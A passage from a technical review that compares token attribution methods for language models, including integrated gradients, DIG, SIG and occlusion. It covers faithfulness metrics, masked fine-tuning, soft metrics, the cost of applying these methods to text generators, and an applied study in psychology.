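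They tested a version of Gemma fine-tuned for each dataset and a version trained only to follow general instructions. They counted a text as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. For the general version on SST2, this test flagged 93% to 99% of the texts with mask tokens, but only 1% to 11% of the edited ones. For the fine-tuned version, it flagged at most 2.3%, whatever the replacement.

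The rankings of attribution methods followed the same pattern. With the general version, the three editors largely agreed, while deletion, mask tokens and the other simple replacements gave inconsistent rankings. With the fine-tuned version, all the replacements gave similar rankings. This is reassuring for the comparisons of DIG and SIG, which also use fine-tuned classifiers. But the check depends on the model's own estimates of how likely texts are, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes these estimates worse. A low rate of flagged texts may partly reflect the model's reduced ability to detect strange ones. Hase and colleagues' fine-tuned models were clearly sensitive to the choice of replacement.

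The tests included occlusion but not DIG or SIG. The table gives the average percentage of tokens hidden for the fine-tuned version with the smallest editor, where lower is better. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the plain gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
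| IG | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Occlusion is well ahead of IG on both sets of film reviews, even though the test replaces words with fluent text instead of removing them. That suggests SIG's lead over IG doesn't come only from its resemblance to the metrics. The size of the lead is less informative, because IG ran with a zero baseline and only five steps. The editor that replaces the words also adds a new uncertainty, because it may succeed by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. In that case, the test measures where the model is easiest to fool.

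### Models trained to accept masks

Another remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remaining. This reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points but improved it on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the replacements almost disappeared.

The explanation scores also changed, by different amounts for different methods. On SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 82 to 75 points while IG's rose from 34 to 43. Before the new training, LIME had a worse sufficiency score than Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction (20.0 against 11.9, where lower is better). Afterward, LIME had the better score (27.1 against 31.0). Because the training produces a different model, the explanations may have changed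 along with the reliability of the metric, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tuned models on texts with anywhere from none to all of the words masked, and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts. To test whether ordinary fine-tuning also prepares a model for masks, they masked every token. Ordinary RoBERTa models then did worse than always picking the most common class, while models given masked fine-tuning matched that baseline. A statistical test of the models' internal activations found masked texts consistently similar to the training data only after masked fine-tuning.

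Their metric masks 10% of the tokens at a time and recalculates the attributions after each step, so when one of two redundant words is masked, the other can move up the ranking. The score is the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the method, in percentage points. Higher is better, and a negative score means the method does worse than random masking. The table gives the results for RoBERTa on SST2 and on bAbI-2, a set of artificial reading questions. "Signed" means the words with the largest positive scores are masked first, and "absolute" means the words with the largest scores are masked first, regardless of sign.

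| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| IG, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

SIG's exact word scores are occlusion scores, so the signed rows are the closest thing to a comparison of SIG and IG on a model that accepts masks. Occlusion clearly beats IG on SST2 and ties with it on bAbI-2. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore not needed to explain its lead on SST2's film reviews. But the method and the metric still overlap, because both work by masking. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected masking-based methods to do well on models with masking support.

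On SST2, ignoring the sign of the attribution scores makes a larger difference than switching from occlusion to IG. A comparison that sorted one method's words by signed scores and another's by absolute scores would therefore mostly measure the effect of the sorting.

### Soft versions of the metrics

The standard metrics treat a word just inside the top 20% entirely differently from a word just outside it. Soft metrics avoid the cut by damaging every word in proportion to its score. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, a paper on attribution for text generators, give the procedure. For a word with the score $s_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered embedding for soft comprehensiveness is

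$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1 - s_i),$$

so each entry becomes zero with probability $s_i$. A word with a score of 0.8 loses about 614 of its 768 entries, and a word with a score of 0.1 loses about 77. Soft sufficiency does the reverse and keeps each entry with probability $s_i$. Both versions then measure the fall in probability, as before, and adjust it for the model's output on an empty input.

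This uses the sizes of the scores, whereas the standard metrics use only their order. SIG's results would therefore also depend on how its scores are normalised and how negative scores are treated.

Soft metrics don't make the inputs any more familiar to the model. An embedding with most of its entries set to zero doesn't match any word's embedding and may be far from all of them. On average, the altered embedding is $(1 - s_i)x_i$, a point on IG's straight line from a zero baseline. A soft metric would therefore test DIG on inputs much like the ones DIG was designed to avoid.

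Standard and soft metrics can also disagree. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, averaged scores across five attribution methods, including IG, and divided each result by the score of random attributions. On French tasks, standard comprehensiveness was 1.510 for a French RoBERTa and 1.055 for its multilingual counterpart, which suggests explanations of the French model are much more faithful. Soft comprehensiveness was almost the same for both, at 1.095 and 1.099 respectively. They describe the soft metrics as more robust, but a less sensitive metric would also give similar values for both models.

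### Separating path, baseline and metric

None of these studies applied its remedy to DIG or SIG. The evidence on SIG without word removal comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment with joined texts, where SIG did only somewhat better than an even spread for BERT on IMDB.

A better test would vary one thing at a time. It could combine four paths (IG's straight line, DIG's path, a path with random monotone steps, and SIG's one word at a time) with three baselines ([PAD], [MASK] and zeros), giving twelve sets of scores for each text. Comprehensiveness could then be measured in four ways, by deleting words or by replacing them with [PAD], [MASK] or fluent text from an editor. Running all 48 combinations on an ordinary classifier and on one trained to accept masks would allow the following conclusions.

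| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A method leads only when the metric's replacement matches its baseline | Overlap between method and metric |
| One baseline leads on every path and with every replacement | The baseline |
| One path leads from every baseline and with every replacement | The path |
| A lead disappears on the classifier trained to accept masks | Unfamiliar inputs, or a change in what the model relies on |

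The methods should also be tested on a task where the important words are known. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar describe earlier experiments that added artificial clues to real datasets and checked whether attribution methods found them. For DIG and SIG, one could plant two meaningless tokens in the training reviews. Either token alone would make the label positive in one version of the data, while the other version would require both. After confirming that the model had learned the rule, one could score the tokens without using any removal metric. SIG should give each token almost no credit in the first version and full credit in the second, while IG should divide the credit between them in both. The test would also show whether bending the path helps DIG find the planted tokens, though a method that finds artificial clues may still do worse on ordinary reviews.

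## Tests on text-generating models and in applied studies

A text generator produces a new output for every token it writes, so each token needs its own set of word scores, whereas a sentiment classifier needs only one set per text. Most generators also lack the [MASK] token that Enguehard prefers as SIG's baseline, so the user must use padding, a zero vector or another substitute.

### One explanation per generated token

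*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes Inseq, a library that applies attribution methods to text generators. In one example, a model continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box", giving the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99. The attribution scores show that the model relies on "innovate" to start the idiom and then increasingly on the idiom's earlier words.

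SIG would probably show an extreme form of this pattern, because it fixes every other token, including those the model has already written. After "think outside the", the word "box" is likely with or without "innovate" in the text. "Innovate" therefore receives almost no attribution for "box", although the model might never have started the idiom without it.

To explain the whole phrase, one can use log-probabilities as the output. The log-probability of a continuation $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the sum over its tokens,

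$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

so a prompt word's exact SIG score for the phrase is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens. This works only before normalisation, which divides the scores for each token by a different number.

The user also has to choose which number to explain for each token. Explaining the token's probability, the obvious choice, can give a lot of credit to words that only make the sentence grammatical. Sarti and colleagues describe a contrastive alternative, which explains why the model gives one token a higher probability than another. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", one can contrast "barking" with "crying". The probabilities below are invented, and the last three columns give the exact SIG scores for three choices of output. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and the difference between two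 logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

| Replaced word | "barking" | "crying" | Probability of "barking" | Difference in probabilities | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| "dog" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 3.40 |
| "from" | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.225 | 0 |

The word "from" ranks just above "dog" with the plain probability but scores zero with the difference in logits, because it makes both continuations ten times as likely and leaves their ratio at six to one. Inseq offers all three outputs, so two studies that both use SIG can get different rankings from the same model.

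### The cost of long prompts

The computation SIG requires grows with the length of both the prompt and the answer. If a model generates 100 tokens from a 1,000-token prompt, scoring every prompt token separately for each generated token requires integrating along 100,000 paths.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| IG, 50 steps | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| SIG, 50 steps | 5,247,500 | 5,247,500 |
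| Occlusion, one generated token at a time | 105,050 | 0 |
| Occlusion, all generated tokens at once | 1,100 | 0 |

The method in the last row uses the causal order of a generator, in which each token can influence only later ones. A single forward pass over the finished text gives the model's predictions at every position, so replacing one token shows its effect on all later tokens at once. SIG could share its forward passes in the same way, but it would still need a separate backward pass for each generated token. Even with 10 steps instead of 50, SIG would take more than a million passes of each kind in this example.

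### DIG and SIG in Inseq

Inseq includes both methods, and its code cites Enguehard's implementation of SIG as the original. If Inseq follows that implementation, its version of SIG scores each token of the text so far while keeping all the other tokens intact. The exact scores are then occlusion scores, as they are for a classifier.

For DIG, Inseq builds the path from the model's vocabulary embeddings. It also passes on the model's special tokens and, for models that scale their embeddings, the scaling factor, so that the anchors and inputs are on the same scale. Preparing the list of neighbours takes more work for Llama 3 than for BERT, because Llama 3 has about 128,000 vocabulary entries to BERT's 30,000 and therefore about 18 times as many pairs to compare. The list only has to be prepared once per model.

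Inseq can apply IG at an intermediate layer, but it supports DIG and SIG only at the input. DIG is hard to extend to intermediate layers because its anchors are word embeddings from the vocabulary, which exist only at the input layer.

### SIG and occlusion in *Noiser*

*Noiser* tests SIG on six text generators from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its own method, also called Noiser, adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and measures the fall in the output. The tests use Inseq for every method except two that are based on attention.

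The tests use three tasks. Known consists of factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". In LongRA, the model must produce a word related to an earlier one, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan", with an irrelevant sentence in between. For these two tasks, the researchers kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly. In WikiBio, the model writes ten tokens of a Wikipedia-style text, and the score is an average over the tokens.

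The metric combines soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, which here measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift, not just that of the predicted one. The researchers divide each result by the result for random scores, then add the logarithms of the two ratios. Zero therefore means no better than random, and higher is better. The table gives averages over the six models.

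| Task | IG | SIG | Occlusion | Noiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 1.81 |
| LongRA | 2.25 | 1.36 | 3.01 | 5.07 |
| WikiBio | 1.78 | 2.55 | 3.67 | 5.58 |

SIG does worse than IG on all six models in the first two tasks, but better on five of the six in WikiBio. Its lead over IG on sentiment classifiers therefore doesn't carry over consistently to text-generating models. Occlusion beats SIG in 14 of the 18 combinations of task and model.

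The LongRA results probably contain a copying error. The two Gemma models have identical scores, to four decimals, for eight of the ten methods, including IG, SIG and occlusion, even though one model completed 209 prompts correctly and the other 148.

Noiser's large lead may partly come from its similarity to the metric, since both damage embeddings without removing them entirely. This matters less for the gap between SIG and occlusion, because the researchers were proposing neither method. But they also had little reason to look for the best settings for either.

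A second test shows the same gap more clearly. The researchers gave another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only the top-scoring half of the words in each Known prompt and asked it to supply the missing answer. It succeeded on 51% of the prompts when occlusion scored the words, 45% with Noiser, 20% with IG and 18% with SIG. Occlusion was at least 26 percentage points ahead of SIG on every model. The test measures whether the words make the answer guessable, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. But the success rate depends only on which words are in the top half, so occlusion and SIG must have ranked the words very differently.

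### Why two equivalent methods disagree

SIG would give each token the same score as occlusion if both used the same replacement token and the same output, SIG's scores for the entries of each embedding were summed, and its integral was accurate. At least one of these conditions must have failed, but *Noiser* doesn't give SIG's baseline, its number of steps or the way it combined the entries, so it is unclear which. Normalisation can't explain the different rankings because it preserves the order of the scores.

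The way entry scores are combined is a likely cause. Inseq lets users choose the method, and one common choice, taking the length of the vector of entry scores, breaks the equivalence with occlusion.

The two halves of the metric, soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, give some support to this explanation. On Known, SIG averages 0.40 on the first and −0.14 on the second. IG shows a similar pattern, with 0.68 and −0.20, while occlusion is positive on both, with 0.19 and 0.27. IG and SIG both produce a score for every entry, and these scores must then be combined, whereas occlusion produces one score per token. However, a shared baseline could also make SIG resemble IG. *Noiser* describes IG's baseline as all zeros, and if SIG also used zeros while occlusion used another token, the scores from SIG and occlusion would differ even with exact integrals.

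The number and placement of the steps could matter more here than for BERT. All six models rescale token vectors in the way described earlier for LLaMA, so even a tiny vector can have nearly its full effect. As a simple model of this, let the output along the path from zero be

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 0.001^2}} .$$

It reaches 0.995 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and is almost flat after that. The exact score is 1, but a Riemann sum with 50 equal steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, gives 0.003 because the first point comes after nearly all of the rise. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 points gives 1.08, since it places more points near the ends. The unscaled copy that real models also carry forward should make the rise less abrupt.

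An easy, direct check would be to sum SIG's entries for each token in a few prompts and compare each total with the change in output when SIG's own baseline replaces that token. If the two agree, the gap in *Noiser* comes from the baseline or the way of combining entries; otherwise, the integral is inaccurate.

### Comparisons that leave out DIG

*Noiser* doesn't test DIG, even though Inseq includes it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method for text generators with nine others, including IG but not DIG or SIG. HETA combines attention, the curvature of the model's output and the effect of masking each token, which is a form of occlusion.

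When Pramanik and colleagues explain why a new method is needed, they group DIG with gradient times input as a measure of local sensitivity, which can miss a word's influence where the gradient vanishes. That description is wrong for DIG, which adds up gradients along a path as IG does. Their other objection, that IG's scores depend heavily on the baseline and the path, also applies to DIG.

The UDIG experiments on SQuAD don't fill this gap, because BERT selects an answer from a passage instead of writing one. These studies therefore don't show whether a path through nearby words helps with large text generators. They also don't test SIG on a generator that has learned to treat a token as missing. Steerling-8B, the diffusion model trained with [MASK], would be a natural model to test.

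### Choosing a method for psychologists

Aghababaei and colleagues compared attribution methods to find one that could show psychologists which words in a text express agency. On their RoBERTa model, SIG beat IG only in comprehensiveness on very short texts, and it took about ten times as long. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP were much faster than IG but had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four datasets. The researchers chose IG with a zero baseline and 300 steps.

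They preferred the zero baseline partly because the model's output for it was closest to zero at almost all text lengths, so the word scores add up to roughly the agency rating itself. The [MASK] baseline gave the smallest error in the integral but did worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Their metrics may have hidden some differences between IG and SIG. They ranked words by absolute score and measured the absolute change in the rating, because agency ratings can be positive or negative. Suppose removing one word lowers the rating by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3. Removing both may leave the rating unchanged, in which case the method that found them gets a comprehensiveness of zero. In Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's tests on SST2, the gap between occlusion and IG was also much smaller with absolute scores than with signed ones.

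Aghababaei's master's thesis at the University of Padua (2025) covers the same comparison with the same models, datasets and settings, but describes the result differently. Aghababaei calls SIG's attributions the most accurate and faithful, with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency across the datasets. The thesis's results by text length are more modest and closer to the article's, with SIG slightly ahead below ten tokens and the two methods converging on longer texts. Aghababaei also chooses IG because SIG is slower. The running times are the same as in the article but are given for 50 steps, not 300, which would make SIG even slower with 300 steps.

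Aghababaei and colleagues then asked three psychologists to judge IG's highlights on 178 texts. The psychologists found that IG usually marked the words that expressed agency, but in about 20% of the texts it also marked words that didn't. They didn't judge SIG, so their ratings can't show which method people would find more plausible.

They also did not see IG's raw scores. The software first adds up the scores for the pieces of each word, then removes scores whose sign conflicts with the overall rating and hides those below the average. It also groups negations, because IG tends to give most of the credit in "not lazy" to "not". The code in the thesis gives every word in such a group the group's total, so the total for "are not lazy" appears three times and the displayed scores no longer add up to the rating. SIG would not solve the problem of negation, since it also scores "not" and "lazy"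 separately. Masking the whole phrase would measure its effect directly, with one additional forward pass.
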